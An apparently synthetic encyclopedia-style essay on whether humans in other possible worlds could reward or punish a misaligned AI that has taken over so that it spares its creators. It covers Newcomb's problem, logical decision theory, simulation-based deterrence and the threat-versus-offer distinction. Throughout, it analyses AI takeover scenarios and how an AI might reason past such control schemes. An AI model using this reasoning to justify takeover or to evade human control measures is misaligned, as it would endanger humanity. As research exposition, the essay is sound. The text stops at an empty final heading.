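# Threatening or rewarding an AI from other possible worlds so that it spares humans

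## What would it mean to reward or punish an AI from another world?

An artificial intelligence is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Most work on AI safety tries to avoid building such a system, or to keep control of one. A small literature, most of it on forums and mailing lists, assumes that both efforts have failed, and that the AI has taken over and left its human creators with nothing to bargain with. Several writers have proposed that humans in another possible world, where alignment succeeded and a friendly superintelligence works on their behalf, could bargain for them. These humans could predict or simulate what the misaligned AI does to its creators, and respond. A payer rewards AIs that spare their creators, and a punisher penalises AIs that kill them. If the AI foresees the response, it has a reason to leave its creators alive, even though it will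 never meet the payer or punisher.

Writers use "world" in different senses here. Some mean the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs. Others mean only the different ways history might have gone, where the AI cannot be sure which history it is in. The argument depends on the AI giving such worlds some weight in its decisions, and the amount of weight matters a good deal.

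### Why the AI would kill anyone

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such a machine does not hate people, but that sparing them would mean fewer paperclips and nothing in its goal makes up for that loss. His opponent saw no reason to find the scenario plausible, and everything that follows assumes it.

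The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the AI could kill humans because it wants the Sun's energy, even if it doesn't want their bodies for raw material. If it encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the star's whole output, the biosphere freezes, even if the AI never thinks about it. Extra energy early on also speeds up the AI's thinking and its probes, which can then reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them too far away.

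The AI would give up very little by leaving a gap in the shell for Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts the loss at about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the AI's income, and compares it with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault would say no, and an AI that cares only for paperclips gains nothing it values by sparing Earth. But because the loss is so small, a fairly small reason would be enough to change the AI's decision, and those who would reward or punish it from other worlds are meant to supply that reason.

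### Influence without contact

Acausal influence means affecting what another agent does only through its prediction or simulation of you, with no signal passing between you. The scheme works only if this influence runs in both directions. The people offering the reward must respond to what the AI does, which they know only by modelling it. The AI must also anticipate what they will do, and it can only do so by working out how people like its creators would act if they had survived and prospered.

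Philosophers usually study the prediction route through Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. After the predictor has filled the boxes and left, the player chooses either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

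Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects, taking others' predictions as fixed. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes it as a search for the best spread of outcomes with everything outside the agent's control held constant. The paper contrasts it with evidential decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how likely each state of the world is given that the agent performs the act. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the opaque box is full, it expects $10,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. The $1,000 difference is the same at every probability, so the agent doesn't need a view about the predictor. But a good predictor will foresee this choice and leave the opaque box empty, so the agent nearly always gets only $1,000.

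Logical decision theory (LDT) covers theories, including updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone predicts that output. An LDT agent takes only the opaque box, because the predictor fills the box for agents that reason this way. The predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability a, taking one box yields an expected a × $1,000,000 and taking both yields (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one is better whenever a is above 0.5005. But the prediction must depend at least slightly on what this particular agent will do, and if the predictor fills the box at random, the LDT agent takes both.

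A case with no predictor has moved many people away from causal decision theory (CDT). Two exact copies of a deterministic program sit in identical rooms, far apart. Each can send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. Both will make the same choice, so either each gets a million or each gets a thousand. CDT still recommends keeping the thousand, because neither copy can cause the other to do anything.

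LDT is far from settled. *On Functional Decision Theory* publishes a referee report, written for a philosophy journal, that recommended major revisions to a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It explains why the theory has struggled to win over academic philosophers and argues that the theory is mistaken. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that the theory requires an agent to ask what would follow if its own algorithm returned a different answer, which may be logically impossible, and that nobody has said how to reason from there. The theory matters here because it focuses on the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation it might face. A distant agent that cannot watch the AI act can still form a view of the AI's policy.

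The payers' scheme closely resembles Newcomb's problem. Earth is the transparent box, a sure gain that the AI can take immediately. The reward is the opaque box, and the payers may already have made their prediction by the time the AI decides. The difference is that the planets full of paperclips will exist in the payers' universe, not the AI's, so the scheme can influence only an AI that cares about paperclips wherever they are. Such an AI may spare its creators if it follows LDT, but if it follows CDT and is sure that it is the original, it takes Earth.

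A CDT agent can have a reason to spare Earth, without accepting anything exotic about decision theory, if it takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. Suppose the successful humans run a copy of the AI in surroundings that it cannot tell from the real thing, and watch what it does to the simulated humans. An AI that sees a newly conquered Earth then has to consider whether it is the original or a copy. If it is a copy, sparing the humans causes the people running the simulation to reward it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, regards this proposal as basically the same as "acausal trade", the usual forum name for deals between agents that only predict each other, and finds the simulation version easier to think about. He grants that the trade version has the advantage of making it clearer that the reward uses up someone's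 resources. The successful humans cannot use the planets they give to a simulated paperclipper for anything else.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest statement of this idea that Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other speculative technology. Nelson imagined a rogue AI, let loose in 2040, that wants to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. He proposed to promise publicly that, if humans built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it around 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and run it up to the moment when it believed it was about to destroy mankind. If the copy went ahead, it would lose power and never finish the calculation, but if it relented and rewrote itself to be friendly, it would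 be allowed to finish by harmless means.

The original proposal used both reward and penalty, but later accounts have tended to leave out the reward, no doubt partly because Nelson himself called the scheme "AI Deterrence". Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, summarises the 2007 promise and mentions only switching the copy off. The line between Nelson's reward and penalty is not very sharp in any case. The copy would never have run without the promise, so whether switching it off counts as a penalty depends on what one compares it with.

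Nelson also promised that after a good outcome he would ask the friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best, and would then act as though he had made that one. He developed this idea on his blog as the "Open Promise", which he limited to about one part in 100,000 of humanity's later resources. It excluded anything that later society might consider blatantly unethical, such as inflicting pain on simulated beings. The blog mentions a precursor, a 2004 thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. In it, a villain called Dr Evil learns that a duplicate of him exists and faces torture unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil ought to give in because he cannot tell whether he is the duplicate, though Elga admitted he was somewhat uncomfortable with this conclusion.

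Nelson was never very confident in the plan. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he listed ways it could fail: people might not bother to run the simulations once the danger had passed, other possible simulators might outweigh the friendly ones in the AI's calculations, or the AI might be unable to conceive of being simulated. He also listed the possibility that an AI might consider the approach "coercion" and, as a matter of policy, ignore it or retaliate.

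Meanwhile, the proposal was shifting from deterrence towards trade. Commenters on the forum LessWrong recast it as cooperation between rogue and friendly AIs that simulate one another, without a human having to act first. Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the simulation version, which he called "anthropic capture", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this version, an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Bostrom listed it among methods of controlling what an AI does, rather than what it wants.

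In 2022 Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known attack on the belief that AIs which follow LDT would be generous to humans out of a general spirit of cooperation. He argued that such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and that it would not give in to threats. The idea that humans in luckier worlds could reward the AI came up mainly in the comments, where, by Matolcsi's account, Soares grudgingly conceded that it might work. He doubted that those humans would offer enough, because they might be too rare, might not know which of many strange goals to advance, and might prefer to use their planets for something else.

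Matolcsi wrote his essay in reply to Soares, who he thought had refuted the weaker versions of the idea but not the strongest. In that version, humans in worlds where they have succeeded provide a reward worth several times what the AI would give up by sparing Earth.

### One planet against ten

A numerical example can compare payers with punishers. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has taken over and would give up one planet, the Earth, by sparing its creators. It values planets linearly, so ten are worth ten times as much as one, wherever they are. It gives a weight of 0.8 to worlds where it really holds the Earth and nobody will step in, and 0.2 to worlds run by payers or, in the other version of the example, by punishers. On the simulation route, these weights are the AI's probabilities of being the original or a copy. On the prediction route, they are how much each kind of world counts in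 its decision. The AI gives up nothing by sparing humans in the worlds run by payers or punishers, because it has no real Earth there.

The payers give 10 planets to an AI that spares its creators. The punishers make an AI that kills its creators lose something it values at 10 planets, for example by destroying paperclips that would otherwise have existed. The figures of 1 and 10 come from Matolcsi, who says he made up the 10. The weights are only illustrative, and he would give the simulated case a weight well above 0.2.

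Now let the AI take the distant response as fixed. It treats the payers' or punishers' rule as it would treat a posted price or a law of nature, something already in force that does not depend on how the AI deals with proposals of this sort. Measured in planets, against a world where nobody responds and the AI kills everyone, its prospects are these:

| Who responds | AI spares its creators | AI kills its creators | Margin for sparing |
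|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Punishers | −0.8 × 1 = −0.8 | −0.2 × 10 = −2.0 | 1.2 |

Under either scheme, sparing humans leaves the AI better off by 1.2 planets, because 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The break-even point is also the same. If the distant worlds have weight w, sparing them is better when 10w is greater than 1 − w, which means w must be above 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if sparing humans means giving up c planets and the reward or penalty is R planets, w must be above c/(R + c), so a larger R can make up for a smaller weight.

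In the comments on his own essay, Soares considered the possibility that humanity is 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with even odds. Successful branches would then have a weight of about 1 in 4 × 10²², and anyone offering a reward from those branches would have to offer roughly that many planets for one Earth. Matolcsi thinks the true weight is much higher. Their disagreement matters equally for rewards and punishments, because a low weight discounts both by the same factor.

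If anything, punishment seems to have the advantage over reward. If a reward scheme works, whoever offered the reward has to hand over 10 planets. If a threat works, whoever made it has nothing to carry out, and gets the same behaviour from the AI just by being believed. Yet Matolcsi does not want to take part in threatening the AI, Soares expected a capable AI to ignore threats, and Nelson, who had started out with deterrence, came to worry that the AI would ignore them. An AI that takes the response as fixed has no reason to treat a penalty of 10 planets differently from a reward of 10, which leaves open why anyone should think the two differ.

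## What makes a proposal a threat and not an offer?

In the example of one planet against ten, sparing its creators beats killing them by the same amount whether the AI faces payers or punishers, so it can't tell which scheme it faces by comparing its two options. The wording doesn't help either, because "spare them and I pay you" and "kill them and I withhold payment" describe the same conditional.

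To tell the schemes apart, the AI also needs to know what it would have got if nobody had proposed anything. In the example this baseline is 0 planets, because the AI takes the Earth and nobody responds. An AI that refuses the payers stays at 0, while one that refuses the punishers falls to −2.0. Even an AI that gives in to the punishers ends up at −0.8, so it would have preferred that they never got involved.

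It is easy to choose a baseline without noticing. Matolcsi would give 10 planets to an AI that leaves humans alone, minus a deduction in proportion to the number of humans it kills while taking over. An AI that kills a tenth of humanity might therefore get 9 planets, which could be called either a smaller reward or a fine of one planet. "Smaller reward" seems the better description because the AI was not due any planets, but that reasoning already assumes a baseline in which the AI gets none.

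### What is normal and what is owed

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to define coercion. According to Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, most of them have followed Robert Nozick's 1969 approach, which treats coercion roughly as one agent using threats to pressure another's will. On Nozick's account, a threat makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events.

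"Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morality requires. The two normally coincide. Strangers don't usually shoot people for keeping their wallets, and have no right to, so a robber with a gun is making a threat in either sense. The two senses differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every day, then says that tomorrow he will hold off if and only if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick judges such proposals against whichever course of events the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

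For punishers, the two readings give the opposite results. An AI that has just conquered its world can normally expect to do as it likes with the people in it, so punishment would leave it worse off than it expected. But it has no right to kill them, and the punishers could claim to be doing only what courts do to murderers. Measured against what the AI is entitled to, they take nothing away. Nozick's rule still makes their proposal a threat, because the AI prefers the course of events in which nobody interferes. That seems the right result for predicting what the AI will do, because a paperclip maximiser has no reason to measure its losses against a human view of what it deserves.

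The moral baseline matters more to the people deciding whether to make the threat. Mitchell Berman holds that threatening is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that this explanation is inadequate. Neither someone who bluffs nor someone who falsely warns of harm from another source plans any harm, but the bluff can be worse than the false warning, and wrong in a different way. If Anderson is right, humans who announced a punishment they never meant to carry out would still have done something wrong.

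Harry Frankfurt thought that the normal course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the debate, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with how things would stand without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant the customers have no goods, so even an expensive sale is an offer. This baseline also sensibly classes the payers' proposal as an offer, since without them the AI has the Earth and no extra planets.

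A sale has the same form as a robber's demand, because the seller also attaches a consequence to keeping one's money, but shopkeepers don't coerce their customers. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* groups Nozick's account of coercion with others that look at how the target's situation changes. The alternative is to look at the coercer as well.

*Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a harder case. Smith watches a lot of television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith proposes to change this habit if Jones pays him. One theorist accepts that his own account makes this proposal coercive, even though Smith has done nothing to Jones. Whether paying an AI to give up killing people amounts to a ransom is a similar question. The notes also report that Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a 1987 book on coercion, thought several baselines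 were useful and that the choice between them depended on what was at issue. Here the main issue is whether an AI would respond to the proposal, so the AI's own baseline matters most.

### The forum argument about "blackmail"

Forum writers approached the question through decision theory, where they already had a rule of thumb, "don't respond to blackmail". The rule appeals because nobody gains by threatening a target known to refuse, but the writers were less sure what counted as blackmail. In a LessWrong post, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Nesov (2010) defined blackmail as presenting someone with two options that are both worse for them than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer better. In ordinary bargaining, the same two options can both be better for them than the default.

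Nesov worried that once somebody has made a proposal, the target knows that the default, in which nobody makes it, did not happen. The target has to choose between the remaining options, and their payoffs may look the same whether the proposal is a threat or an offer. He pointed out that if we ignore the default, leaving your car intact becomes "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car". He suspected that "blackmail" is just what a mind's unexplained verdict against cooperating feels like from the inside. If so, the rule would not help an AI, because the AI would have to work out whether to refuse before it could tell whether the proposal was blackmail.

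A commenter suggested asking what the proposer would do if it did not think the target could respond to incentives. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and a passer-by demands $1,000 to save the child. By this test, the demand is blackmail if the passer-by is a decent person who would have saved the child anyway, and trade if the passer-by is a paperclip maximiser that would have walked on. Nesov objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not well defined. The description doesn't rule out an agent that gives away $1,000 by default.

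The test also favours agents who enjoy doing harm. Another commenter imagined a person who likes blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. This person would have blown up the car even without hoping for money, so the test classes the demand as trade, though almost anyone would call it blackmail. An agent could also give itself sadistic tastes so that the test would class its threats as offers. The commenter who proposed the test anticipated this and suggested looking back to before the agent changed its tastes, because it would not have changed them unless it expected its targets to respond.

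Moral expectations came up repeatedly in the discussion. When firefighters strike, the union and city hall each accuse the other of endangering people because they disagree about what should happen by default. Two powerful agents with the same kind of disagreement might each think the other was making the threat, and go to war.

Soares has a more technical idea of a threat. Commenting on Matolcsi's essay, he argued that certain AIs would treat the simulation scheme as a threat and ignore it, because the proposer would have had no reason to approach an AI that was sure to refuse, and because the AI would have been better off if nobody had approached it. Only the second reason distinguishes threats from offers, since a shopkeeper also has no reason to make offers to people who never buy anything. It is close to what one commenter had told Nesov, that you want a threatener to pick someone else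 but a trader to pick you. Soares had used a similar test for trade in his 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, where a paperclipper bargains only if it expects more paperclips than it would otherwise have had. The baseline in these comparisons is still Nesov's missing default, but it depends only on what the target values, not on what it deserves.

Carrying out a threat also often leaves the threatener worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob refuses, Alice has to give up $500 to carry out her threat, which leaves her with $9,500 and him with nothing. A payer, by contrast, has to give something up only if the AI accepts, because the payer then hands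 over planets it would otherwise keep.

This partly answers Nesov. Alice can still choose whether to press the button after Bob refuses, so we can work out what she would lose by pressing it without imagining a world in which she never spoke to him. But we have to know the proposer's payoffs as well as the target's, and the method fails when the proposer loses nothing by doing harm or enjoys it. For example, this test doesn't count the proposal from the man who likes blowing up cars as a threat either.

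### Five schemes

In the simplest scheme, the rewarders give an AI 10 planets if it spares its creators and nothing if it doesn't. This is an offer by every test so far, at least if the rewarders only predict what the AI will do and never run a copy of it. It would become a threat only if the AI would have received planets anyway, perhaps from a generous civilisation that gives some to everyone, and the rewarders proposed to withhold them.

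Threats and offers are harder to tell apart when humans create the AI they are bargaining with. Nelson's plan was to switch off a copy that destroyed mankind. The copy believes it has just taken over the world and expects to keep running, so from its point of view being switched off is a severe penalty. But without the plan, the copy would never have existed. One could also compare the penalty with what humans would do with a copy that was already running and that nothing could sway. They might switch it off to save resources, or keep it running out of kindness.

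Using an earlier starting point for comparison showed that the man who acquires a taste for blowing up cars is making a threat. In this case it tends to excuse the simulators, because before they acted there was no copy for them to harm. It would excuse almost any treatment of the copy, as long as the copy's life was slightly better than not existing. It is also unclear who the target is, because the simulators want to change what the original does but can reward or punish only the copy.

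Matolcsi wants to treat uncooperative copies well, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the bargaining does not count as a threat in decision theory. He wants every AI to benefit from being created, whatever it then does. In his main scheme, the worst outcome for most AIs would probably be retirement on a modest server. He also thinks most AIs would be glad that the simulators had created other versions of them. A paperclip maximiser loses no paperclips when one of its copies goes to live on a server, and an AI that only wants to survive gets what it wants. Both would have little reason to wish that nobody had run the copies, although a copy that thought it owned the world would find the server disappointing.

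The server could still become a threat if the simulators made it worse on purpose. A commenter on Nesov's post recalled that nineteenth-century railway companies fitted third-class carriages with deliberately uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class. People resent this even though a third-class ticket is better than no ticket. A small server that takes few resources to run is just a small reward, but simulators who put extra effort into making life on it unpleasant would be doing what the railway companies did.

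Giving AIs a server creates a different problem when survival is all an AI wants, because then even an AI that kills everyone gets everything it wants. For these AIs, Matolcsi proposes making the chance of survival depend on how they treat humans. An AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity is certain to survive, one that leaves humans alone has a 50% chance, and one that harms them without need has at most 25%. This fits awkwardly with what he describes as his usual practice of giving servers even to AIs that don't cooperate. If a server is the normal treatment, then switching off at least three in four of the harmful copies takes away something they would otherwise have had, in order to influence AIs like them. Carrying out this threat takes no resources, since a copy that is off uses none.

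Whether this AI would have been better off left alone depends on how it counts its copies. Suppose the one original would certainly survive if left alone, and the simulators run nine copies that it cannot distinguish from itself. All ten make the same choice, and the original survives whatever they choose. An AI might add up the expected number of survivors, or it might average its chance of survival over the ten places in which it could find itself.

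| What all ten do | Expected survivors | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No copies exist | 1 | 100% |
| Harm the humans (25% for copies) | 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 | 32.5% |
| Leave the humans alone (50%) | 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 | 55% |
| Hand over power (100%) | 1 + 9 = 10 | 100% |

An AI that adds does better in every row than it would with no copies, so for that AI the scheme is an offer. An AI that averages loses unless it hands over power, which only gets it back to where it started. It would have good reason to call this a threat, even though being created gave every copy a chance of survival. Matolcsi's safeguard protects each copy taken separately, but not an AI that cares about its prospects across all of them.

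The averaging AI seems to be the kind Soares had in mind, since he was discussing AIs that weight their experiences by how many instances have them. His objection is strongest when simulators create many copies and give them little. Running 99 copies instead of nine worsens the AI's prospects by lowering the average for harming the humans to about 26%, even though no copy is treated any worse. In the comments, Matolcsi replied that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximisers, not with AIs that value instance-weighted experience, and that he never threatened to destroy paperclips. That is a fair defence of his main proposal, but not of the survival scheme, which he conceded was likely to fail for other reasons. Another commenter accepted that simulating an AI that values instance-weighted experience could be a threat, but thought a deal should be possible if people gave the copies enough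 that the AI would be happy to be simulated.

Some minds might be worse off existing than not existing. Matolcsi considers an AI that is constantly miserable because most of the universe is not made of paperclips, but does not want anyone to switch it off. He refuses to simulate such an AI, mainly on moral grounds, though he also thinks it might see the creation of more miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in. As a result, if an AI like this arose in the real world, it could infer that it was not in one of his simulations and feel free to kill everyone.

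The classification below assumes the target is either a paperclip maximiser or an AI that only wants to survive. "Disputed" means the verdict depends on whether a mind's makers owe it continued existence.

| Scheme | Against what the AI expects | Against what its makers owe it | Against nobody running copies | Against how they would treat a copy nothing could sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 10 planets for sparing, nothing otherwise | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |
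| (b) They switch off a copy that kills | Threat | Disputed | Offer, but a threat if the AI averages its survival | Threat only if they would have kept it running |
| (c) They keep such a copy on a modest server | Threat if it expected to keep its world | Offer | Offer | Offer, unless they made the server worse on purpose |
| (d) Survival odds of 100%, 50% and at most 25% | Threat | Disputed | Offer, but a threat if the AI averages | Threat if a server is normal treatment |
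| (e) Many copies, each with a low reward | Threat | Offer if each is glad to exist | Offer, but a threat if the AI averages | Offer, unless they would have given more |

A related proposal, the karma test, is even harder to classify as a threat or an offer. A powerful civilisation would simulate agents that falsely believe they rule their universe, and watch how they treat weaker beings. It would introduce itself to the kind ones and give them resources in the real world. It would be slightly less generous in fulfilling the harsh ones' wishes, but would not punish them too severely, because it might be undergoing a karma test itself.

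Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with. If the testers give 10 units to kind agents and 4 to harsh ones, the harsh agents still have 4 more than if nobody had created them. But if the testers would have given 7 to any agent whose conduct they could not affect, the kind agents get 3 more than that baseline and the harsh ones get 3 less, so the proposal is half offer and half threat. It may be worse when compared with how the testers morally ought to treat the agents, because the testers would also edit the agents' minds so that they never noticed certain parts of mathematics and logic.

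The line between threats and offers is principled in the clear cases and rather blurred in between. A proposer who gives an AI planets for sparing humans, and otherwise leaves it alone, is making an offer whichever baseline one chooses. A punisher who gives up its own resources to destroy paperclips is threatening any AI that cares about paperclips, whatever one thinks the AI deserves. Nesov was right that the payoffs of the target's two remaining options cannot distinguish a threat from an offer. To do that, one must also consider what the target would have had without the proposal, which is a matter of fact even though it concerns a world that never happened. The facts are hardest to establish when the proposer has created the target and the harm consists of withholding something that takes few resources to provide. In that case, a humane simulator and an AI that averages over its copies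 could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the AI is facing a threat.

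## Why might an AI refuse threats and still accept offers?

In the example of one planet against ten, the AI treated the response from other worlds as fixed, so a penalty influenced it just as well as a reward. But people in other worlds who can predict whether an AI would kill its creators can probably also predict how it would react to a threat. If they expect it to ignore a threat, they may not bother to make one. The AI can therefore influence which proposals it faces by choosing a policy for responding to them.

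### Choosing a policy

Suppose first that punishers make threats only where they expect them to work. Making a threat here means adopting the rule that an AI loses 10 planets' worth of paperclips if it kills its creators. Before adopting the rule, the punishers predict how the AI would react. If it would kill its creators anyway, the rule would achieve nothing and carrying it out would use up resources, so they don't adopt it. The AI then takes the Earth without being punished and stays at the baseline of 0. If the AI would give in, they adopt the rule, and the AI gives up the Earth in the worlds where it really holds it, so it loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 planets.

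Payers can also choose to do nothing for an AI that would turn them down, which leaves it at 0. An AI that would accept still comes out 1.2 planets ahead.

| Who responds | AI's policy is to refuse | AI's policy is to go along |
|---|---|---|
| Selective punishers | 0 | −0.8 |
| Payers | 0 | +1.2 |

The AI's best policy is to refuse the threat and accept the offer, even if it cares only about paperclips, because both choices get it more of them. Refusing no longer leads to the loss of 2.0 planets that made the threat look effective, because a selective punisher never threatens an AI that would take the punishment rather than give in.

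Giving in to a threat also encourages others to make threats, while a successful bargain encourages others to trade, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out. A punisher who knows that the AI gives in has no reason to demand only the Earth. The AI would lose 2.0 from the penalty and 0.8 from each planet it surrenders, so it would hand over up to 2.5 planets before preferring the penalty. The next punisher could then make its own demand.

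*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same argument about a blackmailer who can predict an agent from its source code. It recommends choosing the best policy instead of the best act at each moment. Under the best policy, the agent refuses to pay even after it observes that the blackmailer has released a virus, because a blackmailer who predicts refusal has no reason to release one. Agents that choose this way are called "updateless" because they choose a policy before taking their observations into account.

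*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish something embarrassing unless you pay $100, and who would not have made the threat without expecting you to pay. Most people, whatever their decision theory, agree that you should commit beforehand to refusing if you can. They disagree about what to do if the threat arrives and you have made no such commitment.

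### After the threat arrives

*Functional Decision Theory* recommends refusing even after the threat has been made. In its example, a blackmailer writes only to people it expects to pay $1,000, but has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment from someone who would refuse. An agent with a policy of paying always gets the letter and loses $1,000. An agent with a policy of refusing almost never gets it and has an expected loss of $900, which implies that the blackmailer would do about $1 million of damage. If the refusing agent does get the letter, it still refuses, knowing that it is one of the few the blackmailer misjudged.

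Wolfgang Schwarz, the referee whose report appears in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this insane. If you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never be in such a position again, he thinks you should obviously pay. You have already been blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", even if people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also notes that an agent can refuse blackmail without any new decision theory if it is proud enough to prefer ruin for both itself and the blackmailer over paying. That works for people, but a paperclip maximiser has no pride, so to refuse it would need to reason about policies or to have committed itself earlier.

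Schwarz's objection is somewhat weaker here because the AI never receives a letter. It has to work out that punishers might exist, and when it decides what to do with its creators, it still doesn't know whether any punisher has threatened it. An AI that follows CDT would still treat whether it has been threatened as already settled, and would give in if it thought punishers were likely enough. The refusal argument therefore applies only to AIs that reason in terms of policies, and whether real AIs would reason that way is a separate question.

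### Punishers who would punish anyway

Some punishers might punish whether or not their threats work, because they think that murderers deserve it or feel bound by a promise. Let u be the share of punishers, by weight, who penalise an AI for killing its creators even if they know that it ignores threats. The rest are selective and spare such an AI. An AI that refuses therefore loses 0.2 × 10 × u, or 2u. One that gives in loses 0.8 whatever u is, so refusing is better only if u is below 0.4.

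| Share who punish regardless (u) | AI refuses | AI gives in | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | Refuse |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Equal |
| 0.7 | −1.4 | −0.8 | Give in |
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | Give in |

The last row is the original example, in which the response was fixed. The limit of 0.4 also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If punishers destroyed something worth 100 planets to the AI, it would lose 20u by refusing, and would do better to give in once u passed 4%.

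Mistakes also count towards u. A punisher who wrongly expects the AI to give in and feels obliged to carry out the penalty does as much damage as one who never cared whether it would give in. In the letter example, the damage is a thousand times the demand, so refusing is worthwhile only if the blackmailer errs less than 0.1% of the time. The assumed error rate of 0.09% is barely low enough. Our AI can tolerate much worse predictors, because the penalty is only two and a half times as bad for it as giving in.

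### Soares's argument with an imaginary objector

Most of Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* is a dialogue, in which an objector proposes a way to influence an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. In the few worlds where humans survive, they would run many copies of the AI and give zero reward to any that tried to betray them. Soares calls this a threat. He says an AI that gives in ends up in a universe with many copies of itself that get an average reward of 0.5, while one that refuses very probably ends up in a universe with a single copy that gets 1.

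The objector replies that the humans will make so many copies that refusing turns out worse. Soares asks why they would do that, since they would have to see correctly that the AI does not give in to threats and then spend their resources on punishing it anyway. He thinks anyone who defends the threat because it might work has "already lost", because a person with that motive is a selective punisher, whatever they claim, and would stop once they saw that the threat didn't work.

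That is a good answer to people who talk themselves into sounding determined, but it doesn't address people who really would punish a refuser. When the objector asks about someone who reasons badly and carries out the threat for no particular reason, Soares says the punishment wouldn't exactly depend on whether the AI gives in, so the AI might as well ignore it. He seems to overlook that the penalty still depends on whether the AI kills anyone, even though the punisher's decision to adopt the rule doesn't depend on the AI's policy. If all punishers were like this, the AI would do better to spare its creators.

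Soares concedes that an LDT agent could give in to someone foolish enough to carry out useless threats, as long as this would not encourage anything else it might meet to become equally foolish. But he thinks it would. If the AI gave in to everyone who seemed insensitive to its policy, other agents could extort it by altering their own minds so that they no longer cared whether threats worked, and then hiding the change.

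So u depends partly on the AI's policy. Suppose 50% of all punishers would now punish regardless, but only 10% are like that by nature. The other 40% altered themselves because they expected the AI to give in to such people. If the AI takes the 50% as given, its expected loss is 1.0 if it refuses and 0.8 if it gives in, so it gives in. But if the punishers had foreseen a policy of refusal, the 40% would not have altered themselves, and the expected loss from refusing would have been only 0.2. An LDT agent compares 0.2 with 0.8 and refuses.

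How the AI treats one player also depends on everyone else it might deal with. Soares explains this using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. An LDT agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But it cooperates with the rock if a tenth of the players it expects to meet are such rocks and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate even with a rock. Soares weights the players in the population by their wealth, measured in paperclips.

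The humans who would punish this AI might control very little of that wealth. If 70% of them were certain to punish regardless, giving in would save the AI 0.6 planets. But it would still do better to refuse if giving in led other agents to make demands that took more than 0.6 planets from it, and an AI that expects to own thousands of planets could lose much more than that.

Soares calls his view of what the AI would be up against a pretty strong guess, and there is no obvious way to check it. The population the AI faces could also make following FDT a disadvantage. Schwarz notes that someone might set out to punish agents for following FDT, and in a world full of such people an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

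The reasons for refusing threats don't give the AI a reason to turn down payment. Soares conceded that humans in surviving branches might buy an asteroid for humans in the others. He called the prospect "pretty dicey" because of the price and the practicalities, but never suggested that an AI should refuse such payments on principle.

### Who adapts to whom

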